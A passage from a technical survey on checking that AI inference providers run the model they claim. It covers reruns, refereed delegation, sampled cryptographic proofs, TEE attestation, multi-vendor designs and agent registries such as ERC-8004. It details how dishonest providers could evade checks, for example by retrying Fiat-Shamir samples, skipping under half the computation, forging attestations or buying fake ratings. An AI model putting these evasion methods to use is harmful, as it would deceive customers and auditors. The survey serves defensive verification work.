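| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Cannot detect it |

For 4-bit weights, both methods scored above 0.999 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Token-DiFR needs more text because a slightly altered model still produces the same token more than 95% of the time, so a matching token is weak evidence of which weights were used.

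The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. Verifiers then couldn't detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 from the average gap. Giving more weight to rare large gaps made the change detectable, as did using the same hardware on both sides. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding.

Rerunning is cheap because prefill is often three to five times as fast as generating text, according to Karvonen and colleagues. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 5,000 tokens costs a cent or two. A customer of an open model can already run this check by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. However, the check covers only requests made at that setting, and a dishonest provider could treat those requests differently from the rest.

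For closed models, only someone who has the weights can use either method, such as a developer looking for faults in its own service. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed one such fault, a bug that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and had gone unnoticed for weeks. In case (c), an auditor who has the weights could use either method to check public answers if the developer also disclosed the hidden prompt and the seeds.

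### Several providers and a referee

A customer who can't run an open model can pay two providers to run it and compare their answers. If the answers differ, a method called refereed delegation identifies the correct one without repeating the whole computation. Verde, a system from 2025, applies this method to machine learning, and Anchuri and colleagues describe a version with two servers.

Each server commits to a record of its intermediate results. The referee, which can be the customer's own software, requests both servers' results at the halfway point. If the results match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, then computes that step itself. A dispute over a million steps takes about 20 rounds. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that extend the Ethereum blockchain, settle disputes the same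 way.

The result is correct if at least one server is honest. If all of them give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it. Rounding is a problem here too, because two honest servers could disagree if they add the same numbers in a different order. Verde therefore uses software that fixes the order, which according to Song slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58–98%. The customer also pays for at least two runs.

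With a closed model, there may be no independent second server to compare against. In case (a), a customer who suspects a router could compare it with the developer's own service, but that check doesn't help if the customer suspects the developer.

### Opening random parts of a record

Anchuri and colleagues designed a check for a verifier who has only a commitment to the weights. For each answer, the provider also commits to the value of every neuron, the basic unit of a network. The value $a_j$ of neuron $j$ depends on the neurons that feed into it:

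$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ are weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer. The provider opens its value, the values of the neurons that feed into it and the weights between them, and the verifier checks the equation. It then moves to one of those feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

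Anchuri and colleagues check complete paths through the network. They rejected a simpler test of isolated neurons anywhere in the network because the discrepancies between two models appeared mainly in late layers. A check in an early layer would probably miss them, but a complete path always includes the late layers.

Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier full proofs. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the path test never missed a model that behaved very differently from the right one.

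Anchuri and colleagues prove that such a test works if models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different internal values, and if the test can detect that difference. The evidence that these conditions hold is experimental. The guarantee doesn't cover a quantized copy that gives nearly the same outputs, or a provider that invents its record instead of running another model. Anchuri and colleagues leave the second problem open for language models. The check also reveals some of the weights, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

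*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) makes committing to the record faster by treating the model's internal values as multidimensional tables and describing them with polynomials in several variables. For 4,096 values, using two variables instead of one cut the time to construct the polynomial from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. The verifier, which doesn't need a GPU, then asks for values from the layers that matter most to the output. With LLaMA2, the method adds 0.97% to the provider's time, and checking takes 0.12% of the inference time.

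These figures put the overhead of TensorCommitments close to that of well-tuned attestation, but its evidence is weaker than a proof. The commitment guarantees that an opened value is in the provider's record, but Baser and colleagues note that it does not establish where the record came from. Their protection against a wrong output is statistical. The method also needs a trusted setup in which the trusted party publishes the model, so in its current form it doesn't suit models with closed weights.

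### Proving a few blocks

A provider can also split the computation into chunks and give a full cryptographic proof for a random few. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, did this for Llama-2-70B with 163 chunks. The provider commits to the numbers that pass between the chunks, then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and three random others. This took 21 minutes, and checking took 46 seconds.

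The first and last chunks tie the proof to the prompt and the answer. If exactly one of the 161 chunks in between is false, three random checks have a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. If a provider runs a different model throughout, nearly every chunk should be false, so three checks are likely to find one.

Proving fewer chunks saves time, but less than proportionally. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of 47 chunks (15%) took 22% of the time needed for all 47. Lim and Yong's proofs cover an integer version of the model and don't hide its weights.

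### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next, a November 2026 paper by Song, an independent researcher, describes a way to check the floating-point computation that produced an answer while keeping the weights secret. While the model runs, the server records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. The provider then commits to this record and proves randomly chosen blocks. Each proof recalculates a block's result from the recorded inputs and confirms that the recorded output is within a calculated rounding limit. Because each block starts from recorded numbers, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

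The samples are drawn separately from the computation for reading the text, the computation for writing the answer, and the choice of tokens. If they all came from a single pool, few would test the answer when the prompt is long, and a false answer could go undetected. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, writing the answer accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

If a share $\sigma$ of a pool is bad, $k$ samples catch it with probability $1-(1-\sigma)^k$. Song also allows for a provider that makes up to $2^{64}$ attempts to get a favourable sample over the life of the service. The chance that it ever gets an answer accepted with a bad share of $\sigma$ or more in any pool must stay below $2^{-40}$. Song reserves half of this allowance for sampling, so $k$ must satisfy

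$$2^{64}(1-\sigma)^k \le 2^{-41}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives $k = 105$. The samples are weighted by computation, so blocks that require more of it are more likely to be sampled.

| Bad share covered | Samples per pool | Samples in all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 105 | 315 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 615 |
| 20% or more | 327 | 981 |
| 10% or more | 691 | 2,073 |

Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as long. Song's default is 50%, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and the method would not be guaranteed to detect it.

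The samples can still catch smaller amounts of cheating. If 10% of a pool is bad, 105 samples miss it only about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider that generates its own samples can make many attempts, so a customer can't rely on those odds.

Song chose 50% because the common ways to save money affect most of the computation. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, Song substituted another model, rounded the weights to 4 bits and simulated 8-bit weights. In each test, every part of the computation was bad under Song's rule, which counts a step as bad if the steps it relies on are bad.

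Song found no false alarms in 392,928 blocks from honest runs of two small models, nor in a later test of 1.85 million blocks from five models. But with a common default setting in PyTorch, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows in two kinds of matrix product exceeded the rounding limits, by up to 31 times. An honest provider that left the setting on would fail the check. Changing the setting and computing the final scores more precisely reduced throughput by 1.2–2.7%.

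Proving is still slow. Even with only 153 samples, a complete proof for one answer from Qwen3-0.6B took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as producing the answer. FlashProve has a lower slowdown, even though it proves all the computation. The two slowdowns are measured against different baselines, but they don't show that checking random blocks saves time. The slowdown might be smaller for larger models, since the number of samples stays the same. Song's largest test of a complete answer used a model with 4 billion weights and only six samples.

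Song has not shown complete proofs for closed models of 30 billion weights or more, and the current prover needs about 100 gigabytes of main memory even for the smallest model. The faster version lacks a full proof that it hides the weights. Some newer architectures and chips still need their own rounding limits. On long texts, part of the attention computation has so little effect that the check can't detect whether the provider performed it. Song asks providers to publish how large this part is.

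### Committing before the draw

In all sampling methods, the provider must commit to the answer and the full record before anyone draws the sample. If it knew the sample in advance, it could do only the sampled parts of the work properly.

With Fiat–Shamir, a commitment alone doesn't stop a provider from cheating, because it can keep changing the record and drawing new samples until the check misses the false part. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt with GPT-2. In their 70B test, a single false chunk would escape the first draw 98% of the time, so the provider would rarely need to retry. Song's 315 samples are enough to withstand such retries, but three samples are too few.

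The remedy is a random number from outside the provider. Lim and Yong call for an independent service that records exactly one commitment per request before releasing the number, which could come from the auditor or a public source of randomness. If the provider could register several commitments, it could wait for the number and then keep the commitment that suited it. With an outside number, Song reduces the samples per pool from 105 to 51 and accepts an error of about one in a million.

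The same order applies when a verifier samples whole requests. The provider could publish the root of a hash tree over the day's requests and answers, and learn only afterwards which ones it has to prove. Customers could check that their own answers are in the tree. A refusal to provide a proof has to count as a failure, or the provider could decline whenever the sample included an answer it couldn't prove.

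### The odds when sampling requests

Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model for a share $f$ of its answers, and the verifier demands a full proof for a random share $p$ of requests. If a proof always exposes a substituted answer, the chance of catching at least one in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-fp)^n.$$

If a provider substitutes 10% of answers and proves 1% of requests, each request has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. After 1,000 requests, the chance of detection is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Reaching 99% takes about 4,600 requests, of which the provider proves about 46. At FlashProve's lowest price, those proofs cost around 35 cents in total.

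| Share of answers substituted | Requests for a 99% chance of detection | Proofs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 460 | 5 |
| 10% | 4,600 | 46 |
| 1% | 46,000 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 460,000 | 4,600 |

In case (c), the top row applies to a developer that quietly replaces the model for everyone, and a busy service handles 460 requests within minutes. A developer that alters only one answer in a thousand could go undetected for much longer.

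In every row, the provider substitutes about 100 answers on average before a proof exposes one, because each substituted answer has a 1% chance of being in the sample. Substituting answers less often only spreads them over a longer time.

The formula assumes independent draws. Lim and Yong can combine twelve requests into one proof in 182 seconds, about 6.5 times faster than proving them separately. But all twelve then share the same randomly chosen chunks, so the verifier can't count them as twelve independent checks.

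### Penalties and single decisive answers

Even a small chance of detection can deter a provider that expects to keep its customer. If each substituted answer saves an amount $g$ and exposes the provider to a penalty $L$ with probability $p$, cheating loses money on average when

$$pL > g.$$

If cheating saves a provider 0.2 cents per request and 1% of requests are checked, any penalty above 20 cents makes cheating unprofitable. Losing a contract would cost far more. Anchuri and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they accept a lower chance of detection per request. Ong and colleagues imagine a network in which providers check one another and lose money for invalid work.

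Sampling requires a much larger penalty when one answer is worth a lot. In case (b), suppose learning the purchasing agent's price limit is worth $20,000 to the supplier. At a 1% sampling rate, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to deter it. The supplier might not have that much, or might not expect to deal with the buyer again. It needs to substitute the model only once, and there is a 99% chance that nobody checks that answer.

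## Combining hardware, proofs and several chip vendors

Attestation is fast but relies on a chip that the provider may hold. Cryptographic proofs avoid that reliance, but they are slow and take a lot of computation. A verifier can combine the two methods, or use chips from several vendors, so that a cheater has to defeat more than one kind of evidence, although each combination that removes one assumption usually adds another.

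### An attestation at once and a proof later

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of independent servers that answer requests. Each server's operator places a deposit on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. The user encrypts a prompt so that only a server's enclave can read it. The enclave runs the model and signs a hash of the prompt, a hash of the answer and a nonce. The user checks the signature and can act on the answer after about half a second.

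For a set period, anyone can rerun the prompt and dispute the answer. The two sides then narrow the dispute to one layer and one matrix product, as in refereed delegation. A random draw also selects about 1% of batches, and the operator must produce a zero-knowledge proof for one answer in each. An operator who loses a dispute or supplies an invalid proof forfeits the deposit.

With this design, the user no longer has to assume that nobody has broken the chip. Someone with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation but can't win a dispute over a false answer or produce a valid proof of one. In exchange, the user has to assume that somebody is rerunning answers, that honest reruns match exactly, and that the deposit is large enough to deter cheating. A rerun also requires the prompt, which the user encrypted to the enclave, and the weights, which the developer of a closed model keeps secret.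 The random proofs are therefore the only check left on a private request to a closed model. A single false answer in a batch of 100 has a 0.01% chance of being selected for one.

The signed data contains no hash of the weights. The blockchain lists which enclave programs are acceptable for each model, so the evidence covers the weights only if the program checks what it loads.

Chan and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of H100 servers. They report an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of 7 cents per request when 1% of requests need a proof, compared with more than 1,200 seconds and $45 when every request does. These averages appear to leave out the proofs. The paper's formulas imply that proving 1% of requests adds 12 seconds and 45 cents to the average request, bringing its cost to about 52 cents.

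The fee for checking an attestation also looks too low. The paper assumes 2 cents, for 40,000 gas (the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation). According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, checking an Intel quote on a blockchain takes 4 to 5 million gas, or $2.00 to $2.50 at the same price. The six authors who assumed 2 cents all work at DGrid AI, so they have a commercial interest in a favourable result.

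Customers can avoid these fees by checking the evidence on their own computers. Proofs have also become much cheaper since the paper appeared. At FlashProve's price of about 5 cents for a single proof, proving 1% of requests would add an average of about 0.05 cents per request.

Chan and colleagues also tested a rival method, in which a small model grades the quality of each answer. A high grade is weak evidence of which model answered, because a smaller model can be trained to get one. They trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, and it scored 0.89, nearly as high as the genuine 70-billion-weight model at 0.91. Human raters gave the smaller model only 0.52, compared with 0.88 for the genuine one.

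*AZR* (Virani, 2026) matches the evidence required to the risk of each request. A formula scores requests by the money at stake, the provider's record and the sensitivity of the data. Low-risk requests get an attestation, medium-risk ones can also be disputed, and high-risk ones need a proof as well. Virani estimates that this would cut blockchain fees for BERT-Base, a small language model, by 61% compared with proving every request, assuming 40% of requests are low-risk, 40% medium-risk and 20% high-risk. Several of Virani's figures are projections from earlier work. The scheme also depends on an honest statement of the value at stake, because understating it leads to a weaker check.

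In both designs the user receives the attested answer first, so the purchasing agent in case (b) would disclose its price limit based on the attestation alone.

### A small enclave that checks an ordinary GPU

A provider can also keep the GPU outside the trusted hardware and have an enclave on the CPU check the GPU's results. Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019, introduced this approach for image classifiers. The GPU multiplies the matrices, and the enclave checks each product with Freivalds' method and computes the remaining functions.

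This division is inefficient for language models. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, explain that attention produces tables whose size grows with the square of the prompt's length. In a Slalom-type system, these tables travel from the GPU to the enclave for softmax and back, while each side waits for the other. In their system, VeriAttn, the GPU also computes the exponentials, so the enclave has to check them.

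For a matrix product, the enclave uses a version of Freivalds' check that tolerates rounding. Let $E$ be the table of exponentials, $V$ the table that attention multiplies it by, and $\hat U$ the product that the GPU returns. The enclave draws a secret vector $w$ of random numbers from a bell curve and accepts if

$$\max_i \left|\big(E(Vw) - \hat U w\big)_i\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance set from honest runs. Repeating the check with new vectors makes it less likely that a large error passes.

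For the exponentials, the enclave uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If the scores in a row are $s_i$ and the GPU returns $\hat y_i$ as their exponentials, then for any whole numbers $a_i$ an honest result satisfies

$$\log \prod_i \hat y_i^{\,a_i} = \sum_i a_i s_i,$$

apart from rounding. The enclave computes the right side itself from the model's internal values, which also checks the scores. Suppose the scores are 1 and 2, and a dishonest GPU doubles the first exponential and halves the second. Their plain product would not change. But if the secret multipliers are 3 and 1, the left side becomes 6.39 while the right side is still 5, and the enclave rejects the row. This check needs one logarithm per row instead of an exponential for every entry.

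Chen and colleagues ran VeriAttn on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H20 GPU and four models of 3 to 14 billion weights. With a 6,000-token prompt, the first token arrived 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than with a Slalom-type system. Over a 10,000-token answer, each token took a fifth to a quarter as long as with the Slalom-type system. On Qwen3-14B, checking the exponentials for the long prompt took 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.34 seconds to recompute them in the enclave.

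In 1,000 trials each, the checks rejected all the corrupted results and none of the honest ones. But the researchers corrupted entries at random, by about 1% each, and a deliberate cheat would look for changes that stay within the tolerance. They also didn't measure the same GPU without the checks, so the overhead for a provider is unknown. Four of the seven authors work at Zero Gravity Labs, a company in San Francisco.

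VeriAttn removes the need to trust the GPU and its vendor, so it can work with GPUs that have no confidential mode. The customer still has to trust the CPU's enclave and loses the privacy that a confidential GPU provides, because the operator can read what the GPU processes. The random numbers also have to stay secret, because an operator who extracts them from the enclave's memory can construct false results that pass every check.

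### Both kinds of evidence for every answer

A verifier can require both an attestation and a proof before accepting a high-stakes answer. Each links the answer to the committed weights and the input, so the verifier still has that link if only one of them fails, whether because someone has broken the chip or because the proof system has a flaw.

Combining hardware attestation with proofs of inference gives two layers of protection only for the properties that both verify. If someone has broken the chip's security, a proof of inference can't restore the prompt's privacy or replace the lost check on the agent's software.

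The two kinds of evidence must also refer to the same model. An attestation usually contains an ordinary hash of the weights, while a proof refers to a commitment, and the two values look unrelated. A measured program in the enclave could compute both from the same file and sign them together. The commitment takes 39 minutes with FlashProve, and the provider would run this step once per commitment.

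The enclave should also run the integer version of the model, because a floating-point version would sometimes give answers that the provider can't prove. Virani requires all providers to use one registered integer format.

Requiring more evidence makes a customer reject more honest answers. If an honest provider fails to deliver a valid attestation for 1% of answers and, independently, a valid proof for 1%, a customer who requires both rejects 1.99% of honest answers.

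### Vendors in series and in parallel

Most attested AI servers already combine two vendors, usually an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs. This makes the evidence weaker, because the customer depends on both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a cheat has a 5% chance of being able to forge a given vendor's attestation. If the CPU and GPU both have to be sound, as links in a chain do, the chance that at least one fails is

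$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%.$$

Two complete systems from different vendors can instead work in parallel. Both run the request, and the verifier accepts the answer only if both attest to the right model and their results agree. A cheat then has to fool both systems, and if their failures are independent the chance is

$$0.05^2 = 0.25\%.$$

The independence matters more than the number of vendors. Let $c$ be the chance of a common failure that defeats every vendor at once, and $p$ the chance that one vendor fails for other reasons. With $n$ vendors in parallel, false evidence passes with probability

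$$c + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

| Arrangement | No common failure | 2% chance of a common failure |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 5% | 6.9% |
| CPU and GPU that must both be sound | 9.75% | 11.6% |
| Two systems that must both be fooled | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| Three systems that must all be fooled | 0.01% | 2.0% |

If there is a 2% chance of a failure that affects all vendors at once, adding a second vendor cuts the risk by two thirds, and adding a third barely changes it. These are the chances that a scheme is broken at all, so repeating the same query doesn't reduce them.

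A verifier that accepts evidence from either of two vendors gets no protection from the second. The provider can submit evidence from whichever vendor it can forge, so the risk rises to 9.75%.

A shared part also limits the gain. Suppose one server has an Intel processor, the other has an AMD processor, and both use NVIDIA GPUs. False evidence passes if NVIDIA's attestation fails or if both processors fail:

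$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0025 = 5.24\%.$$

That is little better than depending on one vendor. If each processor's enclave checked its own GPU, as in VeriAttn, the verifier would no longer depend on NVIDIA and the risk would fall back to 0.25%.

### Do vendors fail independently?

Software flaws often affect only one vendor. Fabricked, for example, broke AMD's attestation but not Intel's. A cheat who relies on software flaws would probably need to find two separate ones to defeat both vendors' attestation.

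Physical attacks are much less independent across vendors, because Intel and AMD protect memory in similar ways and TEE.fail worked on both. Someone who owns both servers can attack both. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also all American companies, so one government could pressure all three.

The program that checks the evidence can be another shared point of failure. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that many blockchain projects check attestations with software from one company, Automata, which has deployed it on 11 networks. The TEE.fail researchers got the software to accept a forged quote on a test network. Any project that relied on this check alone would have accepted the same forgery.

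Virani has the same problem with the watchers who rerun answers. If three independent watchers are each online 99% of the time, the chance that all three are absent is one in a million. But that figure doesn't apply to an attacker who can break the enclave and pay the watchers to stay silent, and in that case Virani's cautious estimate gives the watchers no credit. Likewise, a 2% chance of a common failure might be reasonable for a reseller that rents from two cloud companies, but it is far too low for an inspected state that owns both machines.

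### Running one model on two makes of chip

If both systems generate the whole answer, the provider pays for it twice. The second system can instead run the model over the finished text in one pass, which is three to five times as fast as generating it, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The extra cost is then about 20–33%, plus the work of maintaining software for two kinds of hardware.

Two systems with chips from different vendors round numbers differently, so the verifier has to compare their answers within a tolerance, as Token-DiFR does. If the answers differ by more than the tolerance, the verifier knows something is wrong but not which system is at fault.

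The weights may also need a different number format on each chip. The hashes of the converted weights would then differ, so the developer would have to publish a reference value for each version or prove that all versions came from the same original weights.

A closed model's developer has to release the weights to both enclaves, and an attacker needs to break only one to steal them. With the illustrative 5% risk per enclave, using both lowers the risk of a false model to 0.25% but raises the risk of theft to 9.75%. The same risk applies to the customer's prompt. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* states the general rule that adding operators makes results harder to falsify but secrets easier to leak. Splitting the secret between operators would avoid this, but computing on the split data is slow and requires heavy network traffic.

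Running a model on several vendors' chips in parallel therefore works best for open models and public prompts. In case (c), an evaluator could rerun a sample of public test questions on a second vendor's chip without exposing any customer's data. A developer with closed weights would still have to trust both enclaves.

### Where the machine stands and who guards it

Using chips from a second vendor helps little if the same dishonest operator holds both machines, so some customers want evidence of who holds them. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, points out that anyone can run this firmware at home and get an Intel attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

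Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let a hosting company sign the identifier of each processor it controls. The identifier already appears in Intel quotes, so the customer can check that the company has endorsed the machine. A cheat who extracts a key from a server at home would have an identifier that the company hasn't endorsed. After a suspected theft, the company can reset the processor, which gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement. As of the first half of 2026, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Amazon's attestations and Microsoft's certificates already identify the cloud company, though only for their own clouds.

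Proof of Cloud, a project supported by several blockchain companies, relies on outside witnesses instead of the hosting company's word. At its first level, people verify that a particular provider controls a particular machine. A second level would add cryptographic evidence linking the machine to the cloud, and a third would monitor it continuously. Only the first level was operating when the Ritual engineer reviewed the project, and the public register of machines was not yet searchable. Checking processors one at a time also takes too much labour for a large data centre.

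With evidence of custody, the customer no longer has to assume that a cheat can't physically tamper with the machine, but does have to trust the hosting company's guards or the witnesses. A witness's visit also proves only where the machine was on that day.

A tamper-evident housing can reveal whether someone opened a server between inspections. An inspector could seal the server in a case with a surface pattern that is hard to copy, photograph the pattern, and compare it at the next visit. The case has to enclose the memory modules as well as the processor, because the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 worked on the connection between them. The DDRop attack needs only brief, one-time access to the hardware, and a good seal would show that access. But inspectors would discover a broken seal only at their next visit, and every repair requires a new seal. A housing that erases the keys when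 somebody opens it would act immediately, but it could accidentally shut down machines that nobody has tampered with.

### Chips that both sides can audit

In case (d), the guards work for the inspected party, and each side may distrust the other's chip industry. One proposal is to build the security-critical parts from a public design that both sides can examine. Gloria Z argues that components shared by groups who distrust each other tend to become public goods, as happened with encryption methods and the Linux kernel.

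Publishing a chip's design doesn't show that the factory followed it. The Trustless TEE Initiative plans to combine open designs with IRIS, a way of inspecting finished chips without destroying them. The two sides could then pick chips at random from each delivery and compare them with the design. Sampling can reveal a change made to many chips but would probably miss a change made to a few.

The signing keys need joint control too. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more keys. For example, each side could certify a separate key in every chip, and a valid attestation would need signatures from both keys. Neither government could then forge an attestation alone by pressuring its own vendor. The inspected party could still forge one if it extracted both keys from a chip, so the chips would still need protection against physical attack.

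A complete processor may be too complex to audit within a few years. A smaller, auditable chip could perhaps check the work of ordinary GPUs, as the enclave does in VeriAttn. That would leave much less hardware to examine. But VeriAttn's enclave ran on 16 virtual processors with 128 gigabytes of memory, far beyond today's open security chips, and nobody has shown that a simple chip could keep up with the GPUs.

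Even a perfect chip could attest only to the work it runs. Gloria Z therefore proposes combining attestation with random challenges and measurements of the whole building. An inspector could demand a calculation on the declared weights, with a deadline a GPU could meet only if the weights were already in its memory. The inspector could also record traffic through a gateway and have enclaves repeat the declared computations for a random sample of it. Power and network measurements should also match the declarations. An operator hiding a forbidden model would have to falsify all these signals consistently, which is harder than forging one.

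### Registries that accept several kinds of evidence

A purchasing agent that meets an unfamiliar supplier needs to find out what evidence the supplier offers. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) propose an Ethereum standard for this in *ERC-8004*. It defines an identity registry that points to each agent's description, a reputation registry for client feedback, and a validation registry for independent checks. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists attestations, proofs of inference and reruns backed by deposits as the checks the standard can record, and describes it as still a draft in June 2026.

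Someone requests a check by naming a validator and submitting a hash of the data it needs. The validator can be a program on the blockchain that checks an attestation, or a group that reruns the job. It replies with a number from 0 to 100. A contributor to the public discussion of *ERC-8004* describes how one agent could use this to pay another. The buyer deposits the money in advance, and the blockchain releases it once the agreed check succeeds.

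The standard removes the need for one central body that certifies agents, but the buyer must decide which validators to trust. A score of 100 might come from a proof, from an attestation that leaves out the weights, or from a validator the supplier runs. A purchasing agent that treats these scores alike is only as well protected as the weakest method allows, just as it would be if it accepted either of two chip vendors. The agent needs its own list of acceptable validators and what each one checks.

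Checking attestations on the blockchain also takes a lot of computation. A developer at the company Sparsity warned in the discussion of *ERC-8004* that a check can exceed the network's computation limit, and recommended checking attestations in batches off the blockchain. The buyer then has to trust whoever runs the checks, or repeat them.

The standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its use there and on two other blockchains up to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the network, had a valid description that listed a service. They found no confirmed main-network deployment of the validation registry, the part designed to record attestations and proofs, so in practice agents could consult only identities and ratings.

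The ratings were easy to manipulate. Xiong and colleagues estimated that a fake rating typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers on the three networks as probably coordinated fake accounts. The registry also sets almost no limit on rating size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single new rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

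Registration has grown quickly since then. By October 2026 the commercial tracker ASPERN had counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of them with a readable description (*independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*). Ten addresses had written 42% of all ratings. These counts measure interest in the registry and don't show how many agents offer evidence about their model.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Agent Name Service, a rival standard, concentrates on the operator. The Linux Foundation took it in on 10 November 2026, according to 3BL's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The standard links an agent to an internet domain through certificates and a public log, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity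 for AI agents*. A purchasing agent can use the standard to confirm that it has reached the supplier's real agent, but it still needs an attestation or a proof to learn which model that agent runs.
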